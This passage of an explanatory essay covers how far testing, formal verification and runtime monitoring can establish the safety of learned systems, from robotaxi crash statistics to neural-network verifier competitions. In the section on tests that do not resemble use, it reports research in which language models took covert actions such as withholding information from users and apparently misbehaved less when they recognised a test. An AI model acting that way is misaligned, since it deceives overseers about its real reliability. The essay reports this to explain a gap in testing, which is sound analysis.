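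Testing can take much less time for systems that make decisions infrequently, because the calculation depends on the number of trials. If a program makes one decision a day and engineers can test each decision in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's waiting time drops to 1.3 years. They warn that this rarely helps with real-time control, and that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

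The limits of testing apply to conventional software too. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" software reliability can be justified scientifically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. Engineers of conventional software can also check the code against its specification. Developers of a learned model usually have no specification, so they depend more heavily on tests.

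### How many miles driverless cars need

Human drivers fail often enough that testing driverless cars against them is at least conceivable. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at RAND, calculated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no worse. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three, which divides three by that rate, gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

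Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Paddock said that even 10 million miles would be too few to support statistical conclusions about safety. By the rule of three, 10 million miles without a death is still consistent with a rate of up to 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate.

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Measuring their death rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths, because the 95 percent margin of error on a count is roughly twice its square root. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

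Injuries are much more common than deaths. RAND gives 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a car would need to drive just under 4 million miles without an injury to show that it matches human drivers. This is why evidence on injuries arrived years before any evidence on deaths.

### The record so far

Waymo has published the longest record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same places.

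| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The 95 percent reduction is based on very few events. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The low count could partly be luck, since the usual 95 percent confidence interval for a count of 3 extends up to 8.8. If the true expected number of crashes were 8.8, the reduction would still be about 85 percent.

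Waymo produced these figures itself, using a method that its researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published in a peer-reviewed journal after 56.7 million miles. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes that met this standard than human drivers did. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo also had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, which is close to the company's own figure.

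The two analyses differ more for individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found 35 percent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. The analyses count different crashes and also use different human benchmarks. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous. The choice of benchmark strongly affects the result. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 on its Phoenix one. Compared with the Phoenix benchmark, Waymo's San Francisco cars would have 66 percent fewer injury crashes instead of 90 percent fewer.

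Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions with other vehicles. The reduction in these crashes is only 48 percent, compared with 96 percent for crashes at intersections. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. Part of the remaining risk therefore comes from other people's driving, although a car that brakes unexpectedly can contribute to being hit from behind.

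### What the record leaves out

Waymo's total is now within 4 million miles of RAND's 275 million, but this doesn't establish how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. RAND's figure applies only if no one is killed over those miles, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in them. The death rate RAND used is also a national average that includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison.

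The comparison provides no evidence about driving in snow, which hardly falls in the five cities, and it doesn't adjust for the time of day. The cars also travel only on roads mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or in old cars, so the figures don't compare Waymo with a sober person in a new car. Both analyses depend on mileage data that Waymo supplied. Other companies publish no mileage data, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

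The results also depend on which crashes are counted. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV on a freeway whose driver tried to get around a Waymo car and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison excludes freeway crashes, and it would also exclude a crash on an ordinary street if nothing touched the Waymo car. Police statistics treat human drivers the same way, but the rule would still hide a tendency to cause crashes among other road users. The comparison also omits illegal passes of school buses unless someone is hit.

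Zipper (2026) took a sceptical view in January in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. He is still right about deaths, by Waymo's own account. But scepticism about the reduction in injuries has become hard to defend for the streets and cities in these studies, since an outside analysis using a different method found nearly the same reduction.

The 271 million miles combine many versions of the software, and Waymo keeps releasing new ones, so more driving will not close the gap in evidence about new versions. If a new version behaves like the old ones, their record is good evidence about it. But a tester would want to know whether it does, and driving 275 million miles to test every release is not feasible.

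### When the test does not resemble use

The rule of three assumes that the test cases come from the same source as the cases in use. Suppose the delivery firm's 1,000 test labels consisted of 990 printed and 10 handwritten ones, and the model read them all correctly. The rule then puts the upper limit on its overall error rate at 0.3 percent. But a model that misreads 26 percent of handwritten labels would still read all ten correctly about 5 percent of the time. If the firm then takes on a customer who writes labels by hand, and handwriting rises to half of all parcels, the overall error rate could be 13 percent and still be consistent with the test results.

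The firm could repair this by testing more handwritten labels, since a label reader behaves the same way whether or not someone is checking it, but a language model may behave differently when it is tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that extra training had reduced covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user. The rate fell from 13 to 0.4 percent of cases in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test, and the researchers found evidence that this recognition made covert actions rarer, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. Suppose a model misbehaves in one ordinary case in 100 but never in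 a case it recognises as a test. If it recognises all of 10,000 tests, it will pass them all, and its failure rate will be estimated at below 0.03 percent, when the true rate is more than thirty times higher. Adding more tests of the same kind would push the estimate even further below the true rate. Copying real requests into the test helps if the model can't tell the copies from the originals, which is hard to check.

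### When developers tune to the test

The other assumption is that nobody has used the test to choose or improve the model. Suppose a developer builds 100 versions of a model, each able to solve 80 percent of all problems of a certain kind, and tests them on the same 500 problems. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest score will be about 84.5 percent on average. On 500 new problems, the version with that score will average about 80 percent.

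Real versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so choosing the version with the best test score inflates that score less than it would if their mistakes were independent. This may be one reason why Recht and colleagues, when they rebuilt the ImageNet test, found little sign that years of tuning had distorted the ranking of models. Scores are inflated more when the test's answers get into the training data.

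This happened with SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which Lauffer and colleagues tested their agents. Its 500 problems come from public software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

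At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, such as using a function name that the description never mentioned. In 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

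The 59.4 percent applies to problems selected for their difficulty, and the rate among the other 362 is probably much lower. But the 82 problems with faulty tests are already 16 percent of the whole benchmark. A model that always wrote correct code but couldn't guess what the faulty tests required would score about 84 percent, barely above the best published result.

Some models seem to have had prior information about what the tests required. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems over 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or details of the text for at least some problems. GPT-5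 had the answers, so a second model checked that it hadn't revealed too much.

Memorised answers raise the score and faulty tests lower it, so a model that scores 80 percent may be able to solve a larger or smaller share of such problems unaided. Comparisons between two ways of training the same base model, like the one by Lauffer and colleagues, are less affected, because both versions start with the same exposure to the answers.

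OpenAI may not be a neutral judge of this benchmark, since its competitors also report scores on it, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, also rates it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, which seemed to have leaked less. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 percent of the replacement's tasks are broken too. Problems that experts write privately are less likely to leak, but developers can still tune to a private test if they get a score after every attempt.

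### Looking for failures

An average over typical cases is a slow way to find rare faults. Testers can instead go where they expect the model to fail.

The simplest way to check whether a system works worse for some groups is to report the test results for each group separately. The National Physical Laboratory did this and found that, at one threshold, false matches were far more common for Black women than for white men. This method needs a lot of data. To show an error rate below 0.1 percent in each of 100 groups, a tester needs 3,000 cases without an error per group, or 300,000 altogether. A tester who compares each of 100 groups with the average at 95 percent confidence should also expect about five false alarms.

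Behavioural tests check one ability at a time with cases written for the purpose. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed CheckList, a widely used scheme for such tests. For a model that judges whether a customer's message is positive or negative, a tester might write hundreds of short sentences such as "The driver was not rude" to check that the model handles negation. Other CheckList tests don't need a known right answer. Replacing "Leeds" with "York" in a complaint should leave the judgement unchanged, and adding "I will never order again" should not make it more positive. In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those who did not and found almost three times as many bugs.

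Engineers call such a required link between outputs a metamorphic relation. The delivery firm doesn't know how long an untried trip will take, but it can check that adding a detour never shortens the predicted time. These checks are easy to run, and a violation proves there is a fault. Passing them is only weak evidence that the model is accurate, because a model that predicts ten minutes for every trip would also pass the detour check.

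Testers can look for failures in a system that acts, such as a self-driving car, by varying the weather and other people's behaviour in a simulator until something goes wrong. Liu and Feng, for example, simulate vehicles that learn to provoke dangerous situations. Such a search finds far more crashes than ordinary driving would, so the raw count exaggerates the danger. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each simulated case by its probability in real use divided by its probability in the simulator.

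Suppose another driver cuts in front of a car on one trip in 1,000, and the car crashes in one of every 100 such cases and never otherwise. The true rate is one crash in 100,000 trips. In 10,000 ordinary simulated trips, a tester would expect 0.1 crashes and would have a 90 percent chance of seeing none. If the simulator makes someone cut in on half the trips, 10,000 trips will include about 5,000 such cases and 50 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so

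estimated crash rate = (50 × 0.002) / 10,000 = 0.00001

which is one in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need 5 million trips to produce 50 crashes, so the tester has saved a factor of 500.

The saving depends on knowledge the simulator can't supply. If drivers really cut in on one trip in 200, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. The car may also fail in situations the simulator never produces. If a fallen ladder lies in the road on one trip in 50,000 and the car always hits it, the true rate is three crashes in 100,000 trips, but the estimate stays at one however many trips the tester simulates.

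### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds a failure proves that the failure exists, but finding none in a million attempts does not establish how rare failures are in real use. The rule of three says that after a million trials without a failure, the failure rate is below three in a million with 95% confidence, but it applies only if the trials are random draws from real use. The attempts in a search are not, and they may all be variations of one harmless scene.

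Finding no failures of a given kind is stronger evidence that a model has none if the search was likely to find them. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a certain fault. If the search would find such a fault 90 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 9 percent. If the search would find it only 10 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 47 percent. Testers can estimate the success rate by planting faults in a copy of the model and counting how many the search finds, though planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in training.

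Testing can prove that a system meets its specification only if it covers every possible case. If a controller has no memory and its only inputs are ten on-off switches, a tester can try all 1,024 combinations, and passing them all proves that the controller meets its specification. But even a 100-pixel black-and-white image has more than 10³⁰ possible versions, too many to try one by one.

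## What formal proof can establish

A formal proof about a network shows that for every input in a stated region, the output has a stated property. Unlike testing, it doesn't require trying the inputs one by one, just as we can prove that doubling any whole number gives an even number without trying them all. The region and the property together form the specification. Someone has to write both as formulas, because a program called a verifier does the proving. If the proof succeeds, there is no failure rate left to estimate, so the sceptic's premise 4 fails for that region and that property.

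### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂

The specification is that y is positive whenever x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. This region contains infinitely many points, so nobody could test them all.

The simplest method calculates the lowest and highest value each quantity can take. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2. These interval bounds give y a lower bound of 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1, which isn't enough to prove that y is always positive. The bound is too loose because h₁ and h₂ can't both be 0.2. h₁ is above zero only when x₁ is larger than x₂, and h₂ only when x₂ is larger than x₁.

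The verifier can therefore split the region in two. Where x₁ is at least as large as x₂, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 0.2, so y ≥ 0.1. Where x₂ is larger, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 0.2, so again y ≥ 0.1. Every point is in one of the two parts, so this proves that y ≥ 0.1 throughout the region.

Bound propagation computes limits layer by layer, and branch and bound divides the problem when those limits are too loose. The verifier keeps splitting undecided pieces until it has proved the property for every piece or found a counterexample, an input that violates the property. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every question given enough time. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete.

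### Straight lines instead of intervals

Interval bounds discard information about how the neurons depend on the inputs. Linear bound propagation keeps this information by enclosing each neuron's output between two straight lines. Let d = x₁ − x₂. For d between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, d) lies on or below the line d/2 + 0.1, so h₁ ≤ d/2 + 0.1. The same argument with −d gives h₂ ≤ −d/2 + 0.1. Adding these inequalities cancels d and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.2, so the verifier can prove y ≥ 0.1 without splitting.

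The lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1, and the best choice depends on the rest of the network. A method called α-CROWN chooses the slopes by gradient ascent, a form of hill climbing. Stopping at a local peak does little harm, because the bound is valid for any of these slopes and a poor choice only makes it looser.

Some verifiers use zonotopes, shapes that keep the same information in another form. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) defines a zonotope as a centre plus fixed amounts multiplied by variables that range from −1 to 1. In the example, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.1a and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.1b. h₁ and h₂ then depend on the same a and b, so the verifier can cancel these variables as it cancelled d.

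Linear bounds can still be too loose to prove a property of a larger network, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, so leading verifiers combine them with branch and bound. They often split on a neuron, assuming its input is positive in one branch and negative in the other. Linear bounds treat each neuron separately, so a plain split may not tighten them. The β-CROWN method solves this by adding each branch's assumption to the calculation as a term with an adjustable weight.

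### Aircraft advice, and why proofs can take so long

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied formal proof to neural networks from a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks' five inputs describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and their five outputs score the possible advice, such as a turn to the left. One specification required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. To check this, the method treats the question as a large set of linear inequalities and puts off deciding whether a neuron is on or off until necessary.

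These 45 networks had 300 neurons each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each proof.

The same 2017 paper, as Lattice Land's *Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation* notes, established that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every puzzle in a large family quickly, and nobody knows a way to do that. A benchmark in the 2026 competition turns such puzzles into networks. Take three switches, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and the rule "a is on, or b is on, or c is off". The expression

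1 − max(0, c − a − b)

is 1 when the rule holds and 0 when it fails, and a neuron can compute it. To stop the verifier from choosing values between 0 and 1, the network can also compute a − max(0, 2a − 1), which over that range is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. With one such neuron for each rule, asking whether the network can reach a certain output is the same as asking whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the rules.

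In the worst case, a verifier has to consider every combination of neurons being on or off. For 300 neurons, that is 2³⁰⁰, or more than 10⁹⁰ combinations. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search tree that grows exponentially, so verifiers need good rules for choosing splits and discarding branches early. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), Davis, Zhou and colleagues had verifiers examine the effects of a split before committing to it, and the verifiers solved up to 57 percent more problems.

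Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard bound propagation has to hold all of a network's weights and bounding-line coefficients on a single graphics processor. They borrow techniques from training large models to spread the work over several processors. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* instead breaks the proof into a sequence of smaller ones.

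### A guarantee from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) avoid this search in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They build a new classifier around the network. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, asks the network to label them all, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common label has probability p₁ and the runner-up has p₂. The new classifier's answer then stays the same for every image within the distance

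R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 99 percent and p₂ is 1 percent, the two labels' positions on the bell curve are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is about 1.16. The formula works because moving the image by a distance of σ can shift a label's position by at most one standard deviation. The leading label starts 2.33 standard deviations above an even chance, so only a move of at least 2.33σ, or about 1.16, can overturn it.

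On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.16 is enough to turn one colour value from black to full brightness. If that distance is spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a standard 224 × 224 colour image, each value can change by only 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

The method doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it can be used on networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, meaning that the label was right and provably stayed the same for any change within that distance. But p₁ has to be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, one can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that p₁ is at least 0.99993, which limits R to about 3.8σ. Larger noise increases the radius but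 makes the images harder to recognise. Labelling one image also takes thousands of runs of the network, which is a lot of computation for a car that processes ten images a second.

### The 2026 competition

The annual VNN-COMP gives the best picture of what verifiers can do. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a tool has to prove the specification or find a counterexample. In the main track in 2026, 13 tools competed on 3,373 problems from 24 benchmarks. The organisers ran all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and an unsettled problem scored nothing, so a guess raised a tool's expected score only if it had more than a 94 percent chance of being correct.

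| Tool | Problems solved | Counterexamples | Proofs | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 94 percent of the 2026 problems, though its team had proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks. It also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

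SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs. On these problems, most failures that any tool could find were easy to find, but proving that no failure existed usually took much more searching.

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and describe it as "vibe-coded". It solved only 56 fewer problems than a verifier based on years of published research, and the organisers, who include Bak, recorded no incorrect results for it.

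The error counts include counterexamples that a tool claimed to have found but failed to supply. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The organisers also seldom know the right answer in advance, so they usually notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. For this reason, some benchmarks have known answers, including the switch puzzles and a set of networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A clean record is therefore evidence from testing, and a bug that all the tools share could go unnoticed.

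A better remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check each step. Users would then need to trust only the checker, no matter who or what wrote the verifier. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition.

The number of problems solved is a poor measure of what can be proved about large networks. Nearly a third of the problems come from a single benchmark whose sentence classifiers have about 4,000 parameters each. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters but accounts for only 18 problems. Some of these allow a change to a single pixel and others a change to the whole image. The two vision transformers, which belong to the same family as most language models, have two and three layers and classify only about 60 and 62 percent of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers made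 them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

### A stable answer can still be wrong

In most of the image problems, the verifier checks whether a classifier keeps its answer when every colour value in a known picture changes slightly. Developers can train networks to make this easier to prove, with some loss of accuracy. The table gives results, in percent, for three networks trained this way. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image.

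| Image collection | Largest change to each value | Accuracy | Right, with a proof that the answer is stable | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |

These classifiers were among the best certifiable ones available, according to the benchmark's proposer. But training a network to withstand changes of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 83.5 to 57.2 percent. Even the larger change is hard for a person to see.

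The proofs also cover only small regions around pictures whose correct label is already known. A new picture from a car's camera will almost certainly lie outside all of these regions. A verifier could check a region around the new picture, but without a label it could prove only that the classifier's answer stays the same throughout that region. This wouldn't show that the answer is right, since a classifier that answers "car" to every picture would also pass.

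Regions based on real movements can be tiny too. In one benchmark, a robot's camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Covering one metre of travel would take 50,000 regions of that size, and that is for one direction of movement in one room.

Proofs cover much more when a network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. For ACAS Xu, a proof can cover every encounter with a distant, slow aircraft, including kinds that never appeared in the training data. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical component will last, and some of their specifications require the estimate to move in one direction when certain inputs do. Another benchmark includes properties that must hold over a control system's whole range of states, though its networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

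Even then, a proof about a single decision may not be enough, because each command affects the next situation. Sasaki et al. describe a separate 2026 competition for networks inside a control loop, where the verifier has to track the whole system over time. Loose bounds are a bigger problem there because the looseness can compound. If the bounds on a car's position widen by 10 percent at each step, they are 117 times as wide after 50 steps, and the verifier may be unable to rule out a crash that could never happen.

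### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the 32-bit format common in machine learning, 100,000,000 + 1 is rounded to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0 instead of 1. Doing the subtraction first gives 1, so the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers.

In the two-input example, rounding would not matter, because y is at least 0.1 and the errors are around a ten-millionth. If the proof had shown only that y is at least a billionth, the computer might still return a negative number. Rounding also affected the competition's rules. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that slightly violated the specification's limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. In 2026 they required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. They still gave full points if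 the output missed by no more than 0.0001, but they no longer penalised another tool's proof because of such a counterexample.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing techniques for verifying networks cannot rule out faults in the software that runs them. It provides 912 test problems written as ordinary program code, so verifiers must account for floating-point rounding. The largest networks in these problems have 170,000 parameters, compared with 138 million in the image classifier VGG-16. Developers can often avoid problems with rounding by requiring a network to meet its specification by a wide margin, but a network trained only for accuracy may not have such a margin.

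### No formula for a pedestrian

A faster verifier would not help with a specification that nobody can write, such as a formula that determines which grids of pixels show a pedestrian. If engineers had such a formula, they could use it in the car and would hardly need to train a network. As a substitute, they can require the network's answer to stay the same when a labelled photograph changes slightly, but this covers only pedestrians who look almost exactly like those in the photographs.

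Some researchers replace the formula with a second network. In one competition benchmark, a generator network produces a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance, and four other numbers control the rest of the scene. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The specification requires this estimate to be close to the distance given to the generator. It covers a range of scenes instead of only images close to one photograph, and the region is much easier to search because there are only five inputs.

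The proof then covers only images the generator can produce. If the generator was trained only on pictures of cars in daylight, the proof does not cover a lorry at night. The gap in the training data has moved from the network under test to the specification. That may still be an improvement, because engineers can compare the generator's pictures with real ones, but they are then relying on testing again.

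### Proofs about language models

The sentence classifiers in the competition avoid the hardest part of verifying a language model. One of them detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, since EU law requires chatbots to answer that question truthfully. A language model first turns the sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. The benchmark treats each set of 30 numbers as a point and uses the smallest box that contains the points for a set of generated paraphrases. The task is to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same label. The proof does not cover the language model, and a paraphrase that was not generated may fall outside the box.

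Researchers have also begun to verify whole models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope method to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and tries to certify that the most likely next word stays the same when the numbers representing the text change slightly. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some certificates turned out to be false. With a factor of 2, the researchers found none in 450 checks, but the share of cases they could certify for changes within a radius of 0.002 dropped from 54 to 40 percent.

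With a factor chosen in this way, the certificates are well-tested predictions, not proofs. The 450 checks also come from only 150 different samples. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 150 independent samples is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2 percent.

Researchers often explain a language model using a simpler stand-in for one of its layers, whose parts have readable labels such as "pathogen". In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) ask how far the stand-in can differ from the real layer when synonyms replace the words of a sentence. They proved a limit on the difference for each layer of GPT-2, but the limits were so wide in the later layers that they doubt whether the explanations mean anything there. Training the stand-in with verification in mind reduced the limit at one layer by about 90 percent.

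Verifiers don't yet scale far enough to follow the synonyms through the whole model, so the researchers built a separate region at each layer from examples. A larger verifier might also have shown that the desired property is false. Replacing a single word with a dictionary synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next word in 21 percent of cases. Some of these changes are not mistakes, since a synonym can alter the meaning of a sentence.

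Other groups are trying different approaches. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) seeks formal certificates that a language model treats people fairly when synonyms replace words. Duong, Le and Nguyen, two of whom develop NeuralSAT, released *ZonoGPT* in 2026, and its subtitle describes it as a step "towards" verifying large GPT models. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes existing verification techniques as not readily applicable to such models and instead puts a limit on the probability of a harmful answer. Such a limit would be enough for some uses, but someone still has to define which answers count as harmful, which is at least as difficult as defining a pedestrian.

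### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more ambitious plan for obtaining guarantees about what an AI system does to the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that others can check.

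For the railway crossing, the specification might be that no train arrives while a vehicle is on the tracks. If, in the world model, the barrier closes at least 20 seconds before a train arrives and every vehicle clears the tracks within 15 seconds, the verifier can prove that the system meets the specification. That proof remains valid, but it does not protect the driver of the slow lorry, which takes longer than 15 seconds to clear the tracks.

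Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is based on this kind of gap. He argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model of the world is accurate. He thinks the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model well enough, such as the human body. Trains and barriers follow a few known laws, but nobody has equations that predict which DNA sequences are dangerous to people or what a crowd will do after reading a message.

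Supporters of the plan have a partial answer, because a world model doesn't have to be exact. An engineer who is unsure about lorries can assume they need up to 60 seconds and close the barrier earlier. The proof then holds for every vehicle within that limit, though drivers wait longer. This caution works when engineers know which quantity is uncertain and roughly how far it can vary. It doesn't help with dangers missing from the model, such as a vehicle that breaks down on the tracks. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose watching for situations that depart from the model and switching to a safer backup, an approach that no longer relies on proof alone.

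The clearest progress since 2024 has been in proofs about ordinary programs. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports AI systems' success rates at writing code together with a proof that it meets its specification: 27 percent in the language Lean, 44 percent in Rust and 82 percent in Dafny. The speaker expects these rates to rise soon. Dafny automates more of the proving than Lean, which may explain part of the difference. The speaker's group is also working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

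The talk concludes, more radically, that people should stop assuming they will deploy powerful networks directly. A network could instead invent a method and write it as a conventional program, with a proof, and people would deploy only that program. It would not matter whether the network had stopped at a local peak or learned from biased data, because the proof does not depend on where the program came from. This plan is attractive for tasks such as sorting a list or encrypting a message, where people can state exactly what the program must do.

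Formal proof is much less useful for tasks such as recognising pedestrians, where people cannot state the requirement exactly. AI systems can also draft specifications, but a person then has to judge whether the draft captures what was wanted. An engineer may well approve a rule for the crossing barrier without thinking of the lorry.

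## Monitoring in use, fallback and the assurance case

Testing and proof both leave gaps, so premise 4 depends on whether engineers can build a trustworthy system around a component they don't trust. Suppose a learned component makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and the safeguards around it miss one such mistake in a million. The whole system then does harm once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that the safeguards are this good takes 3 million staged mistakes without a miss. That is a lot of testing, but far less than the 3 billion hours of driving it would take to test the whole system directly. The safeguards have to detect each mistake and have a safe action to fall back on.

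### A score and a threshold

A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores how unusual each input looks and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The score can be the distance to the nearest training example, or come from the model's confidence. Most classifiers compute a number for each possible answer, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into percentages that add up to 100. A simple detector flags an input when the highest percentage is low.

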